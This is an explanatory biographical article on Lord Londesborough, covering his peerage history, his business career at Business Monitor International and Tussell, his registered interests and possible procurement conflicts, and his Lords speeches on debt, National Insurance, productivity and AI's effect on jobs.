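# Richard Denison, 9th Baron Londesborough: business career and work in the House of Lords

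## The inherited title and election to the House of Lords

Richard Denison, 9th Baron Londesborough, is a British entrepreneur and a member of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament. He first sat there as a hereditary peer, a member who holds an inherited title, for two weeks, until November 1999. He returned as a hereditary peer in June 2021 and served until 29 April 2026, when hereditary membership of the House ended. Since June 2026 he has sat as a life peer, a member whose title and seat last only for their lifetime. He has been a crossbencher, a member of the group that takes no party whip, each time.

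Queen Victoria created the barony of Londesborough in 1850 for Lord Albert Denison, a diplomat and Whig politician. The present baron was eight years old when he succeeded his father. History of Parliament's *Peerage Holding* gives the date as 5 April 1968.

A child could hold the title, but to sit in the Lords a peer had to be 21 and have a writ of summons, the Crown's formal order to attend. Lord Londesborough turned 21 in July 1980, so his age explains his absence for the first twelve years but not for the next nineteen. UK Parliament's *Lord Londesborough*, the official record of his career, dates his membership from 8 April 1996 but lists no event for that day. He may have established his claim to the seat or received his writ then, but this is a guess.

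Lord Londesborough first took his seat in the House of Lords on 27 October 1999, according to Hansard's *HL Deb 27 October 1999 vol 606 c293* (1999), part of the official report of what is said in Parliament. The entry used the set formula "Sat first in Parliament after the death of his father", although his father had died 31 years earlier. The House of Lords Library credits him with 8 years and 5 months as a hereditary member, a total that is correct only if counted from 1996, before he took his seat. Counted from the day he first sat, the total is about 4 years and 10 months, nearly all of it after 2021.

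### Two weeks in 1999

He arrived shortly before Parliament removed most of the hereditary peers. The House of Lords Act 1999 ended their automatic right to sit but let up to 92 of them stay as excepted hereditary peers. According to PoliticsHome, that number was the result of bargaining. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Irvine, proposed keeping 50 temporarily, to encourage a second stage of reform and a largely elected House. Lord Cranborne, who led the Conservative opposition in the Lords, raised the figure to 75, and a further manoeuvre added 15. The holders of two ceremonial offices, the Earl Marshal and the Lord Great Chamberlain, brought the total to 92. The largely elected House was never created, and Lord Londesborough filled one of the extra 15 places two decades later.

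He was not among the hereditary peers who kept their seats in 1999, and his membership ended on 11 November. He spoke once before leaving, and Hansard's index page *Mr Richard Denison* lists no other contribution from him that year.

The speech came on 4 November, in a debate on a report about the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets UK interest rates. The report was by a select committee, a group of members who take evidence and report on a subject. According to Hansard's *HL Deb 04 November 1999 vol 606 cc993-1085* (1999), he rose at 4.18 p.m. and introduced himself as one of the last hereditary peers who would ever make a maiden speech. He had taken his seat days earlier and would lose it within days. He said that a condemned man traditionally gets a final wish before the firing squad, and added, "Mine is to speak on monetary policy before the trigger is pulled."

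After the joke, Londesborough complained fairly sharply on behalf of exporters, drawing on 15 years of building a publishing business that made 90 per cent of its sales abroad. UK interest rates had gone up again that day and stood well above those in Europe and America. High rates raised the cost of borrowing, but he argued that they did more damage by helping to drive up the pound, as they had for three years. To illustrate with round numbers, suppose a firm earns £100 abroad against £90 of costs. If the pound rises by a tenth and the firm holds its foreign prices steady, the same sale brings in about £91, and the profit falls from £10 to about £1. He said sterling had risen by as much as 50 per cent against the currencies of some Asian, Latin American and east European competitors. He also pointed to a £14 billion deficit in goods trade for the first half of the year, and to Marks and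 Spencer socks that were more likely to come from Slovakia than from Britain.

He also thought the internet would hold prices down, since buyers could now compare them in a couple of clicks. In his view, controlling inflation should remain a priority, but inflation was no longer "Public Enemy No. 1", and the Monetary Policy Committee should give much more weight to the burdens on business.

That last request faced a legal difficulty that Lord Peston, who chaired the select committee, had already raised when he opened the debate. The Bank of England Act put price stability first, and Peston thought that a member of the Monetary Policy Committee who tried to play down the inflation target would be breaking the law. Lord Londesborough would have to persuade ministers and Parliament if he wanted different priorities. Other peers disputed the economics. Lord Barnett, a member of the select committee,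 welcomed a report from "the coal-face" but said that nobody could name the right exchange rate. Viscount Weir, a former director of the Bank, sympathised with exporters but doubted that a cheaper currency ever produced lasting growth in national wealth. The manufacturer Lord Paul was closer to Lord Londesborough's position, and said that a move of one pfennig in the exchange rate cost his company £200,000. He regretted that the House would hear no more from the new member, but said that it might see him "in another incarnation".

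### The by-election of June 2021

Whenever one of the 92 excepted hereditary peers died or left, a by-election filled the place. Usually only the excepted hereditary peers of the same party or group could vote. Lord Londesborough returned through a rarer whole-House by-election, in which all members of the Lords could vote.

The vacancy arose when the Countess of Mar retired on 1 May 2020, which the Lord Speaker announced in the *Retirements of Members Debate* (2020), republished by Parallel Parliament. She had been a crossbencher since 1975 and a Deputy Speaker from 2010, according to UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career*. The Electoral Reform Society, which campaigns against hereditary by-elections, pointed out at the time that the House's standing orders required a by-election three months after the vacancy. But the House had suspended all these by-elections in March 2020 because of the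 pandemic, and her seat stood empty for more than a year. The process restarted on 12 May 2021 with a notice to electors that gave candidates until noon on 28 May to register (UK Parliament, 2021).

The electorate was wider because of the 1999 deal. UK Parliament's *Hereditary peers’ by-election* (2021), the notice of 4 June with the list of candidates, explains that the Countess was one of the 15 hereditary peers whom the whole House had elected from among those ready to serve as Deputy Speakers or in other offices. The whole House therefore chose her successor, although it had agreed in 1999 that a replacement need not take on a Deputy Speaker's duties. Under an informal agreement among the parties and groups, members expected the seat to go to a crossbencher.

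Ten hereditary peers stood, and each could submit a statement of up to 75 words. Lord Hampton taught design technology at a state school in Hackney. Lord Meston had been a barrister and then a circuit judge, and had come second in the previous crossbench by-election. Lord De Clifford helped to run a veterinary group. Lord Milverton wrote only that he would try to be "as objective and reasonable as possible."

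Lord Londesborough opened with the story of his single speech, which he called "maiden-valedictory". He then briefly described his career as a correspondent in Iran and Mexico, founder of the information company Business Monitor International, and mentor to start-ups. By-elections had been held for some two decades, but he said he was standing for the first time. He said he would be "an active, engaged member."

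Members voted online, by secret ballot, from 10 a.m. on 15 June until 5 p.m. on 16 June, with postal papers for those who had registered for them. The election used the Alternative Vote, in which each voter ranks as many or as few candidates as they like. A candidate with at least half of the first preferences wins. If no one does, the candidate with the fewest votes is eliminated and those ballots pass to the next preference marked on them. This repeats until a candidate reaches half.

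The Clerk of the Parliaments, the House's most senior official, announced the result on 17 June. The entry in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 17th June 2021* (2021) gives only the winner's name and the number of valid ballots, 317; the detailed figures were available from the Printed Paper Office and online. A written answer three weeks later, in Parallel Parliament's *Hereditary Peers* (2021), reported an electorate of 783, a turnout of 40 per cent and no spoiled papers.

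Londesborough needed 159 of the 317 votes to win, if every ballot still counted in the last round. The Electoral Reform Society's *There is nothing democratic about these by-elections* put the combined votes for him and three Conservatives elected in a separate contest at fewer than 200. A final total between 159 and 199 fits both figures, though it could be lower if many voters ranked only one or two names, or if the society was adding up first preferences.

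Accounts of his return give three different dates in June. Voting closed on the 16th, the Clerk announced the result on the 17th, and Parliament's record starts his second period of membership on the 23rd.

### How far the objections apply

Critics of the by-elections had two main complaints: hardly anyone could vote, and hardly anyone could stand.

Hereditary peers' by-elections often had small electorates. When Lord Walpole's crossbench seat fell vacant in 2017, 31 peers were eligible to vote. Mortimer's *Someone just joined the House of Lords* reported that 27 of them voted and that Lord Vaux of Harrowden won with 16 votes. The Conservative by-election announced alongside Lord Londesborough's had 43 eligible voters and 36 valid votes for three seats, according to UK Parliament's *Conservative hereditary peers’ by-election, June 2021* (2021). Lord Carrington, who was elected with 14 votes,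 told PoliticsHome that at least his electorate was bigger than a Labour one. Labour then had four hereditary members, so when one died or retired, only three remained to choose a replacement.

A vote of the whole House looks much better by comparison. Lord Londesborough's potential electorate was 25 times the size of the one for Lord Walpole's seat, and at most 92 of its 783 members could have been excepted hereditary peers, so a handful of fellow aristocrats could not have elected him on their own. Still, six in ten of those entitled to vote did not do so, whereas turnout in the Walpole contest was 87 per cent. Even fewer members voted in later whole-House contests. UK Parliament's *Hereditary peers’ by-election, November* records 264 valid votes for the next vacancy in 2021, and UK Parliament's *Hereditary peers’ by-election, October 2022* (2022) records 190, for two seats. The public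 had no vote in any of these contests.

The second complaint fully applies to his election. Only hereditary peers on a register kept by the Clerk could stand. The country had some 810 hereditary peers in 2021, according to the explainer *Hereditary Peers*, and most titles pass down the male line. The Countess of Mar had been the only woman among the hereditary members, so when Lord Londesborough replaced her, all of them were men. A bigger electorate could not change that, because it was choosing from the same list. *Hereditary peers* (2021) reported before the November contest that the new Lord Speaker, Lord McFall, also opposed the by-elections. That contest was another whole-House vote in which only men stood.

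Three of the nine candidates whom the whole House passed over in 2021 entered the Lords within about two years, chosen by electorates of 30 and 32, which shows how small the pool was. Lord Hampton beat Lord Meston by 11 votes to 10 in a crossbench-only contest in October 2022, according to UK Parliament's *Crossbench hereditary peers’ by-election, October 2022* (2022). UK Parliament's *Crossbench hereditary peers’ by-election, September 2023* (2023) shows that Lord Meston and Lord De Clifford then won the two available seats, with 23 valid votes cast. By the standards of this system, Lord Londesborough's election by the whole House gave him a stronger mandate than any of the three.

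### Speaking again

He next spoke in the chamber on 27 October 2021, in a debate on the overseas aid budget, 22 years to the day after he had first taken his seat. According to Parallel Parliament's *Overseas Development Aid* (2021), he thanked those who had voted for him in June for "limiting my enforced silence to just 22 years", and said he had heard this might be some sort of record.

The government had cut aid that year from 0.7 per cent of gross national income to 0.5 per cent and set conditions for restoring it, including that underlying public debt be falling as a share of the economy. Lord Londesborough wanted the 0.7 per cent restored and the conditions scrapped. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, had indicated that net debt might not fall until fiscal 2026, so he objected that under the debt test a cut ministers presented as temporary could last four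 or five years and take some £20 billion out of aid in total. He contrasted this with the Bank of England's view that the pandemic might leave the UK economy only about 1 per cent smaller in the long run, and called the cut "grossly disproportionate".

He then asked the minister how many livelihoods a cut of £4 billion to £5 billion a year would affect, and whether anyone in government had tried to find out. His own estimate was tens of millions, based on a report by Bond, a network of British aid charities, which put the number of people reached by UK aid at well over 100 million. His estimate assumes that harm would be roughly proportional to the money cut, but cutting vaccines would not do the same damage as cutting a trade programme. He conceded that such figures were hard to produce but said they mattered.

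## Business career and registered interests

Lord Londesborough worked as a journalist in Iran in 1978 and in Mexico in 1982, according to the UK Government's citation for his life peerage. He was 18 or 19 when he worked in Iran, during a year of mass protests against the Shah, who fled early in 1979. In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could not keep up payments on its foreign debt, which set off a debt crisis across Latin America. His business later dealt with upheavals of this kind.

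In 1984 Londesborough and another journalist, Jonathan Feroze, founded Latin America Monitor. It grew into Business Monitor International (BMI), which covered emerging markets worldwide, and the two men ran it as joint chief executives. Londesborough mentioned 15 years in publishing in his 1999 speech, which is consistent with the founding date.

### What BMI sold

Country risk is the danger that events in a country, rather than faults in a particular project, will cost a foreign company or lender money. A government may fall, a currency may collapse, or a new law may stop a company from taking its profits home. A manufacturer choosing between two countries for a factory would want to know how likely such events were, how fast each economy would grow, and who the local competitors were.

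BMI sold this information by subscription. A library guide from Georgetown University in Qatar lists the service's contents as political and economic risk ratings, economic forecasts, industry reports, and analysis of debt and shares. When Fitch Group (2014) announced that it had bought the company, it described the subscribers as decision-makers at multinationals, governments, universities, financial institutions, investment funds and research centres.

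A report on Brazilian banking costs about the same to write whether ten clients read it or a thousand. Once subscriptions cover the analysts' pay, most of the income from each extra sale is profit. But expansion takes money up front, because the company must hire analysts for a new country or industry before it can sell reports on it.

In September 2009, the American investment firm Spectrum Equity took what it called a "substantial, non-controlling" stake in BMI to help it expand its range of services faster (Spectrum Equity, 2009). Two Spectrum staff, Chris Mitchell and Adam Margolin, joined BMI's board. The parties did not disclose the terms. FinSMEs, a news site on company financing, quoted Londesborough as saying that BMI already had clients in over 140 countries but was still at an early stage of its growth.

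### The company's size and its sale to Fitch

According to the official citation, BMI grew from two co-founders to 300 staff, had clients in over 100 countries and won the Queen's Award for Exports in 1997. The number of countries may be understated, since BMI counted over 140 in 2009 and Fitch Group more than 160 in 2014. An export award would fit Londesborough's description of the business in 1999 as selling mostly abroad, but the citation is the only evidence for the award itself and for the 300 staff. Fitch Solutions, which later absorbed the business, put its analysts at 150, but that figure dates from after the sale and excludes sales and other staff, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the figure of 300.

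Accounts of the sale disagree about the buyer and the year. The citation names Fitch Ratings and gives 2014. Spectrum Equity also names Fitch Ratings on its page about the investment, but its *Fitch Group Acquires Business Monitor International* (2014) names the parent company, Fitch Group. Tussell, which Londesborough now chairs, gives 2015 in its biographies of him.

Records from the time indicate that Fitch Group bought Business Monitor International (BMI) in March 2014. Fitch Group announced the purchase in its own name on 17 March, and Fimalac (2014), the French company that then owned half of Fitch, gave the same month in its results. That December, Hearst (2014), the American media company that owned the other half, listed Fitch Group's four parts as Fitch Ratings, Fitch Solutions, Fitch Learning and BMI. BMI was therefore a sister company of Fitch Ratings, which grades how likely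 governments and companies are to repay their debts. The Middle Market's *Fitch Acquires Business Monitor International* reported that BMI would continue to operate independently. Fitch did not disclose the price.

### Sevenex and Tussell

In 2015 Londesborough and Feroze set up Sevenex Capital Partners, which buys stakes in young companies. It has invested in BorrowMyDoggy, which matches dog owners with people who want to borrow a dog, and in the animated film *Loving Vincent*. It has also backed Social Value Portal, whose software measures the wider benefits, such as local jobs, that suppliers promise when they bid for contracts.

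Gus Tugendhat founded Tussell in the same year. Like BMI, it sells information by subscription, but its subject is the British state. According to Tussell's *About us*, its platform covers open tenders, signed contracts, public spending and early signs that a public body intends to buy something. It also covers framework agreements, standing deals that set the terms for public bodies to buy from approved suppliers. A cleaning company, for example, could look up which councils' contracts were about to run out, who held them and what the councils paid, and start preparing before the next tender appeared. Tussell also sells data on the decision-makers within public bodies.

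Tussell's customers include both government suppliers and public-sector buyers. It says that three-quarters of "Strategic Suppliers", the government's most important contractors, rely on its data, as do buyers in central government, councils and the NHS. Tussell's *Procurement Market Intelligence for Public Sector Buyers* carries endorsements from Essex and Lincolnshire county councils and NHS Property Services. By Tussell's count, the mainstream press cited its data more than 350 times in 2024.

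Londesborough was an adviser to Tussell and then a non-executive director. In *Richard Londesborough appointed as Chairman of Tussell*, Tugendhat (2021) announced Londesborough's promotion to chairman on 4 August, six weeks after his second period in the Lords began. The company then had more than 100 customers, including several ministerial departments. Over the previous year it had doubled its team, nearly tripled its revenue and become profitable. Londesborough was still chairman in 2026.

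### How the Register works

Under the House's Code of Conduct, members of the Lords must list their outside interests in the Register of Lords' Interests. They also declare relevant interests when they speak. Parliament updates the online Register throughout each sitting day, according to UK Parliament's *Lord Soames of Fletching*, and also publishes dated editions.

In the autumn 2021 edition of the House of Lords' *Register of Lords' Interests*, members sorted their interests into ten categories:

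1. directorships
2. paid employment
3. companies under the member's significant control
4. shareholdings
5. land and property
6. sponsorship
7. overseas visits
8. gifts and hospitality
9. other financial interests
10. non-financial interests, such as unpaid trusteeships

The current UK Parliament *Register of Interests* has six categories: paid employment, shareholdings, land and property, sponsorship, overseas visits, and gifts and hospitality. Under these categories, Lord Addington's chairmanship of a computing company has moved from directorships to paid employment, and his entry no longer includes unpaid posts such as the presidency of the British Dyslexia Association.

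Members list controlling shareholdings under heading (a) and smaller registrable ones under heading (b). They do not have to state what a holding is worth. Small earnings can also be registrable. One member's 2021 entry, for example, covered broadcasting fees that might exceed £1,000 in a calendar year. When an interest ends, the entry stays on the register for a time with the end date beside it.

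Registered interests are separate from policy interests, which are the subjects that Parliament's directory of members has listed a member as following. A member can follow technology, for example, without owning shares in any technology company.

### Lord Londesborough's entry

The 2021 edition includes changes dated up to 27 September, three months after he returned to the House, so it contains one of his earliest entries. UK Parliament's *Register of Lords' Interests* lists newer editions, up to 17 September 2026, but searches did not find the text of his 2026 entry. His entries therefore cannot be compared over time, and the 2021 entry does not show what he owns today.

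In 2021 he registered two directorships and 49 shareholdings, one of them controlling. The table sorts the 48 smaller holdings, which the Register lists alphabetically, by type of business.

| Heading in 2021 | What he registered |
|---|---|
| Directorships | Tussell (chairman and director); Sevenex Capital Partners (director) |
| Significant control | Sevenex Capital Partners |
| Shareholdings (a), controlling | Sevenex Capital Partners |
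| Shareholdings (b): software | Adobe, Bitly, DotDigital, Jimdo, Litmus, Lucid, Origami Risk, OurFamilyWizard, PicMonkey |
| Shareholdings (b): online services, data and communications | Activision Blizzard, AllTrails, BorrowMyDoggy, B-Stock, Datassential, Definitive Healthcare, DispatchTrack, Fiverr, Gamma Communications, Goldbelly, GoodRx, Realife Tech, Social Value Portal, Spreedly, Tussell |
| Shareholdings (b): training, recruitment and workforce | Kajabi, La Salle Education, Tenstreet, Verisys |
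| Shareholdings (b): health | Headspace, Livesmart, PWNHealth, Worldwide Healthcare Trust |
| Shareholdings (b): finance | Admiral, Berkshire Hathaway, Intermediate Capital Group, London Stock Exchange Group |
| Shareholdings (b): property and infrastructure | 3i Infrastructure, Persimmon, Target Healthcare REIT, Tritax Big Box REIT |
| Shareholdings (b): industry, energy and consumer businesses | AB Dynamics, Ceres Power, Estée Lauder, Rio Tinto, The Knot Worldwide, Tomra Systems, Unilever, Union Pacific |

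He listed nothing under the other headings, which included paid employment, land and property, gifts and non-financial interests.

The entry clearly shows digital and technology interests. Half of the 48 smaller holdings were in software, online services, data or communications, and several of the others, such as Kajabi, also worked mainly online. The evidence of an interest in skills is weaker, consisting only of Kajabi, which he registered as online training, and La Salle Education, which he registered as online mathematics.

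He described none of the companies as an artificial intelligence business. By contrast, Lord Agnew of Oulton registered shares in an "AI driven tutoring system" in the same edition, and in 2026 Lord Allan of Hallam listed a company that supplies data for training AI models. But these descriptions are only a few words long, and a shareholder in a large software company such as Adobe may have a stake in AI without mentioning it.

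The shares he held in the payments company Spreedly may go back to his time at BMI. GrowthCap's *Spectrum Equity* lists both companies among the investments of Adam Margolin, who joined BMI's board in 2009. The Register does not record how members acquired their holdings.

### Where business and Parliament overlap

According to the official citation, he speaks regularly on the economy and on business, especially small and medium-sized firms. He started a company with one partner, sold most of its output abroad, brought in an outside investor and sold the business. Since then he has backed people trying to do the same. This experience equips him to ask how a proposed tax or employment rule would affect a firm with ten employees.

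Chairing Tussell, a company that tracks public contracts, could make him a better-informed critic of government purchasing in particular. Westminster Brief's *British Industry and Services* reproduces a debate on procurement in which a minister told the Lords that the government spends £400 billion a year, and that targets for departments would ensure £7.4 billion of spending with small and medium-sized firms by 2028. He is well placed to ask whether departments are on course to meet those targets.

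Londesborough stands to gain if more small firms bid for public work, because Tussell would have more potential subscribers. A rule that made public bodies publish more about their contracts would also give Tussell more to sell. When he became chairman, he said that helping companies do business with government had "never been so relevant as the state invests record amounts". In 2021 he both chaired and part-owned Tussell. He had a second, smaller interest in procurement policy through Social Value Portal, since ministers decide how much weight social value carries when public bodies choose suppliers.

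The government is also a Tussell customer. A notice from the Department for Business & Trade (2025) records a contract with Tussell, worth £22,800 before VAT, for research on procurement in the sectors that the government's industrial strategy covers. The department signed the contract on 20 November 2025, when Londesborough was both Tussell's chairman and a member of the Lords. It awarded the contract without competition, and the notice gives the value as below the relevant threshold. The sum is small and there is no sign that he had any part in the deal, but the department is responsible for small firms, one of his main subjects.

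The conflict of interest seems real but narrow. Nearly every member has some stake in interest rates or economic growth, and on those subjects his experience is worth more than any impartiality he is likely to lose because of his shareholdings. Procurement is different because a change in the rules could directly affect the value of a company he chairs.

The duty to declare interests in debate is meant for such cases. Under the Code, an interest is relevant if a reasonable member of the public might think that it could influence what the member says or does in Parliament. Westminster Brief's *Arrangement of Business* (2026) reproduces a reminder, given to members on 29 June, that their first speech at each stage of a Bill should mention any financial interest that bears on the Bill. At committee stage, they should do this when they speak on their first group of amendments, and they need not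 repeat the declaration for later groups. A whip gave the same reminder on 8 July, according to Westminster Brief.

Londesborough met the purpose of this rule in 1999, when he spoke up for exporters and told the House that he was one. The evidence for his recent speeches is much weaker. Parallel Parliament quotes the opening lines of his questions on the labour market in September 2025 and on productivity that October. None of these lines contains a declaration, but such broad questions would not obviously call for one.

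The Procurement Act 2023 would be a better test, because the Lords debated it while he was chairman of Tussell, and Tussell's website has a section to help suppliers prepare for the new law. If he spoke on the Bill, he should have declared the company, but it is unclear whether he took part.

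## Committee work and views on the economy and AI

From January 2023 to January 2026 Lord Londesborough sat on the Economic Affairs Committee, a House of Lords select committee with a broad remit over economic and business affairs. It cannot change taxes or benefits itself, so it has to persuade ministers, and its members' experience helps. In January 2024 the 14 members included a former Chancellor of the Exchequer, Lord Lamont, and a former head of the Treasury's civil service, Lord Burns. The Conservatives, Labour and the crossbenchers had four members each, and the Liberal Democrats had two.

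The House appointed Londesborough and five other new members to the committee on 31 January 2023, according to Parallel Parliament (2023), under a rule that rotates committee places every January. UK Parliament gives 27 January 2026 as his last day. The Senior Deputy Speaker moved that year's rotation motions on the same date, according to Westminster Brief's *Built Environment Committee* (2026), so Londesborough probably left by rotation after three years. However, eight days later he told the Lords that he still sat on the committee, and the government's *Citations for peerages May 26* (2026) gives no end date for his service. UK Parliament's date seems more reliable because it matches the rotation. By August 2026 he had not rejoined the committee or joined another.

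### Inactivity and the national debt

The committee's subjects in his time included the national debt, the ageing population and economic inactivity. People are economically inactive if they neither have a job nor are looking for one, so someone too ill to work does not count as unemployed. The title of the committee's inquiry, "Economic inactivity: welfare and long-term sickness", names two possible causes, which have different remedies. Better treatment might bring back people who left work because they were ill, but ministers would also have to change the benefits rules if the system gives some of them little reason to look for a job.

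Parallel Parliament's *Lord Londesborough Alert Sample* lists the witnesses. The Office for Budget Responsibility gave evidence on 5 November 2024, followed by King's College London on 19 November and the Bank of England on 26 November. The employment minister, Alison McGovern, appeared on 3 December with two analysts from the Department for Work and Pensions. The transcripts of the last three sessions list Londesborough among the members. After further private meetings, the committee's chair wrote to Liz Kendall, the Work and Pensions Secretary, on 20 January 2025.

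That letter was the committee's collective work, but Londesborough later raised the subject himself. On 14 July 2026, according to UK Parliament, he noted that the government wanted 80 per cent of working-age people in jobs but that the rate was stuck at 75 per cent. He asked where the two million extra jobs would come from when hiring had just fallen steeply. His question is a fair challenge to any plan that concentrates on moving people off benefits, because those people also need employers to hire them.

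His views on the national debt are much better documented. The committee published *National Debt: It's Time for Tough Decisions* in September 2024, and held a further session on 28 January 2025 with economists from JP Morgan, Capital Economics and the bond investor PIMCO. When the Lords debated the report on 25 April 2025, Londesborough said he was "growing increasingly cynical" about the country's appetite for tough decisions. Parallel Parliament's *Mansion House Accord* (2025) reproduces the speech.

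He said that public debt had grown almost tenfold, from £300 billion in 2001 to nearly £3 trillion. He thought the financial crisis, the pandemic and the energy crisis explained less than half of the increase. He attributed more of it to low growth and poor productivity, which left the government borrowing at least £100 billion a year even in years without a crisis. He added that the interest rate on the debt exceeded the growth rate of the economy, which makes debt grow faster than output even if taxes cover all other spending. For example, a country that owes £100 for every £100 of annual output, pays 5 per cent interest and grows by 3 per cent in cash terms will owe £105 for every £103 of output a year later.

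By his figures, the government borrowed £152 billion in the year to March 2025 and paid more than £100 billion in interest, so it would have had to borrow up to £50 billion even if it had paid no interest. This is the best support for his claim that the position was unsustainable. The tenfold increase is weaker evidence because it is in cash terms, and prices rose and the economy grew over those years.

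Londesborough proposed a register of what the borrowed money had bought and the return on each investment. He also criticised the fiscal rule that requires only that a surplus be forecast for five years' time, which a chancellor can meet every year without ever running a surplus. He said the OBR had predicted such a surplus in 20 of its 28 forecasts, but the UK had achieved only one in 20 years.

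He did not name a tax he would raise or a programme he would cut. In 2021 he had objected to delaying the return of the full aid budget until debt was falling, and he had spent the winter before the debate opposing the government's largest tax rise.

### National Insurance and small employers

Employers pay National Insurance contributions on their staff's wages, on top of what the staff pay themselves. In April 2025 the government raised the employers' rate from 13.8 to 15 per cent and cut the annual pay at which the charge starts from £9,100 to £5,000. To protect the smallest firms, it also raised the employment allowance, which an employer deducts from its bill, from £5,000 to £10,500. Londesborough put the total cost to employers at £25 billion.

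He spoke at the Bill's second reading, the first general debate, on 6 January 2025, and voted that day on the losing side of a 61 to 46 division. His main objection was to the lower starting point, which he thought punished firms that depend on part-time staff. Under the old rules, a café with 20 part-timers on £12,000 a year owed about £400 for each of them, or roughly £3,000 in total after the allowance. Under the new rules it owes £1,050 for each, or £10,500 in total after the larger allowance, more than three times as much. But an office with four full-time staff on £30,000 pays about £2,000 less than before.

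In committee he argued that the change would hurt students, parents and carers who could not work full time. A quarter of the workforce, 8.4 million people, worked part-time. He signed an amendment to clause 1 from the Liberal Democrat Baroness Kramer and supported another that would have let employers pay a lower rate of 7.5 per cent for part-time work. He declared an interest as an investor in small firms, including some with part-time staff.

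Clause 2 lowered the starting point, and his own amendment to it would have exempted organisations with fewer than 25 staff. The Lords passed the amendment with Conservative and Liberal Democrat support, but the Commons rejected it, citing financial privilege, the elected House's control over taxation. Londesborough then offered a compromise that would let the Treasury exempt small employers later, by regulations that both Houses would have to approve. He asked why ministers "would not want this weapon in their armoury". The Lords passed this too, but the Commons again cited financial privilege and he gave way. He thanked almost 300 peers for their votes and said that the government's policies left him "baffled, bemused and bewildered".

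The compromise was drafted too broadly. Londesborough spoke of employers with fewer than 25 staff, but the text said fewer than 25 "full-time employees". Read literally, that included a chain with 24 full-time managers and hundreds of part-timers, although the Treasury would not have had to use the power that way.

Lord Livermore, the Treasury minister, defended the tax mainly by pointing to the allowance. He said that 865,000 employers would pay no National Insurance and that more than a million would pay no more than before. Londesborough replied that the allowance typically offset the increase only for employers with three or fewer staff. That figure seems too low, because if everyone earns £30,000, a firm with up to six staff pays no more than it did. He was right that the allowance stops offsetting the increase well before a firm reaches 25 staff.

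On 12 February 2025 Londesborough asked how adding an average of £2,400 to the cost of each employee, including the higher minimum wage, could help growth. Livermore said he was sorry that Londesborough could not support the minimum wage, although the question had been about growth. He also cited the Bank of England's view that the autumn Budget would raise GDP by about 0.75 per cent. That estimate covered the whole Budget, so it does not show the effect of the tax rise alone.

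Londesborough had a stronger complaint about the government's impact note. He wanted to know how many jobs the tax would affect in each sector, and ministers had told the House that such assessments were "econometrically impossible". Predicting how many jobs a tax will destroy is very hard, but he had first asked for a count of the jobs to which it applies, which is much easier to produce.

It is hard to say whether the damage he predicted came about. In July 2025 a minister told him that a record 34 million people were in work, according to UK Parliament. A year later Londesborough complained that the employment rate had not moved. Both can be true when the population is growing, and neither figure isolates the effect of the tax.

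He returned to National Insurance in 2026, when the government proposed to limit salary sacrifice. In this arrangement an employee gives up some pay, the employer puts the money into a pension, and neither pays National Insurance on it. The Bill limited this exemption to the first £2,000 a year for each employee. In a debate on 4 February, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *National Insurance Contributions (Employer Pensions Contributions) Bill* (2026), Londesborough objected that middle earners would lose most. An employee who earned less than £50,000 and put in £5,000 would pay 8 per cent on the excess £3,000, or £240, while a higher earner would pay 2 per cent, or £60. He recommended the Economic Affairs Committee's report *Preparing for an Ageing Society* to the House and said that the country was not prepared.

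He also doubted the Treasury's forecast that it would lose only £40 million to £75 million a year before the cap took effect. Start-ups he advised were already planning to use the relief more while it lasted, and he thought the loss might reach hundreds of millions. He admitted that this was anecdotal. In March he backed an amendment to raise the cap to £5,000.

He was equally active on other business law. He spoke repeatedly on the Employment Rights Bill in 2025, usually for amendments to limit new duties on employers, though he also supported creating a commissioner for freelancers. In January 2026 he praised the government for raising the inheritance tax threshold for farms and family businesses to £2.5 million, a change that he and other crossbenchers had advocated a year earlier. When ministers promoted an agreement for pension funds to put more money into British assets, he warned that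 over 90 per cent of start-ups fail in sectors such as technology, and asked how the agreement fitted with the funds' duty to protect pensioners.

On 7 July 2026 he asked why small and medium-sized firms still had only 16 per cent of central government contracts when their share of local government spending had risen to 33 per cent. As chairman of Tussell, which sells data on public contracts, he had a direct interest in this subject.

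### Productivity

Productivity, the amount workers produce in an hour, comes up in nearly all his economic speeches. He discussed it most fully on 22 July 2024, shortly after Labour took office, in a speech that appears in Parallel Parliament's *Civil Service* (2025). He said that 30 years as an entrepreneur had taught him that productivity "is not just structural; it is cultural". He argued that roads, schools and research matter but take five to 25 years to show results, while better management, training and rewards for performance could work sooner.

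He wanted a target of 3 per cent annual growth for five years, which he called "not impossible", and thought it would require productivity to rise by 2 per cent a year. A year earlier he had told the House that the economy grew by 1.8 per cent a year in the decade before the pandemic, with 1.2 points coming from longer working hours and 0.6 from investment and innovation combined. By those figures, his target would have required output per hour to grow more than three times as fast as it had in that decade.

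He also proposed a permanent productivity council, set up by law so that a new government could not easily abolish it. Its members would have first-hand experience of raising productivity, and it would measure how every department's policies affected productivity. In October 2025 he proposed a similar body, an "office for productivity" alongside the OBR. Livermore agreed that the productivity record was dreadful, the worst decade since the Napoleonic Wars, and listed reforms to planning, skills and investment. He thanked Londesborough for the suggestion but did not say whether he would adopt it.

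The proposal is attractive because productivity policy takes longer than most ministers stay in office. But a productivity office would have a broader job than the OBR, which checks a limited set of numbers against rules the government has set for itself. It would have to judge planning, schools, hospitals and management together, and Londesborough has not explained how it would make departments listen. He also raised productivity less seriously in January 2026, when support was growing for banning under-16s from social media. He asked for a similar ban during working hours for civil servants under 60, and Livermore declined.

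### Artificial intelligence

AI is a small part of this work, and Londesborough treats it mainly as a question of productivity. His only long speech on it came on 24 July 2023, in a debate on advanced AI and its regulation. He declared his interests as an adviser to and investor in start-ups, and limited his remarks to AI's economic effects. Parallel Parliament (2023) has the full text.

He had been tempted to let a chatbot write the speech and see whether anyone noticed. He tried two large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and each produced 500 words within seconds that he found "credible if somewhat generic". He predicted that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, would soon write speeches in his style and deliver them in his voice without hesitation, repetition or deviation, a reference to the rules of the radio game *Just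 a Minute*. He asked whether peers found it exciting or alarming that "Peerbots" with deeper knowledge and lower running costs might replace them. A few peers chuckled, according to the Press Association report in LBC's *House of Lords could be replaced by bots with ‘higher productivity’* (2023).

After the joke, he said that perhaps as many as five million British workers faced the same prospect over the next ten years. He gave no source for the number, and described forecasts of AI's economic effects in general as "educated guesswork". Five million is about 15 per cent of the workforce, half the highest estimate he mentioned, which was the loss of 30 per cent of jobs. It is also about double the share that the accountancy firm PwC considered at high risk, which Lord Bilimoria gave as 7 per cent of British jobs in the same debate.

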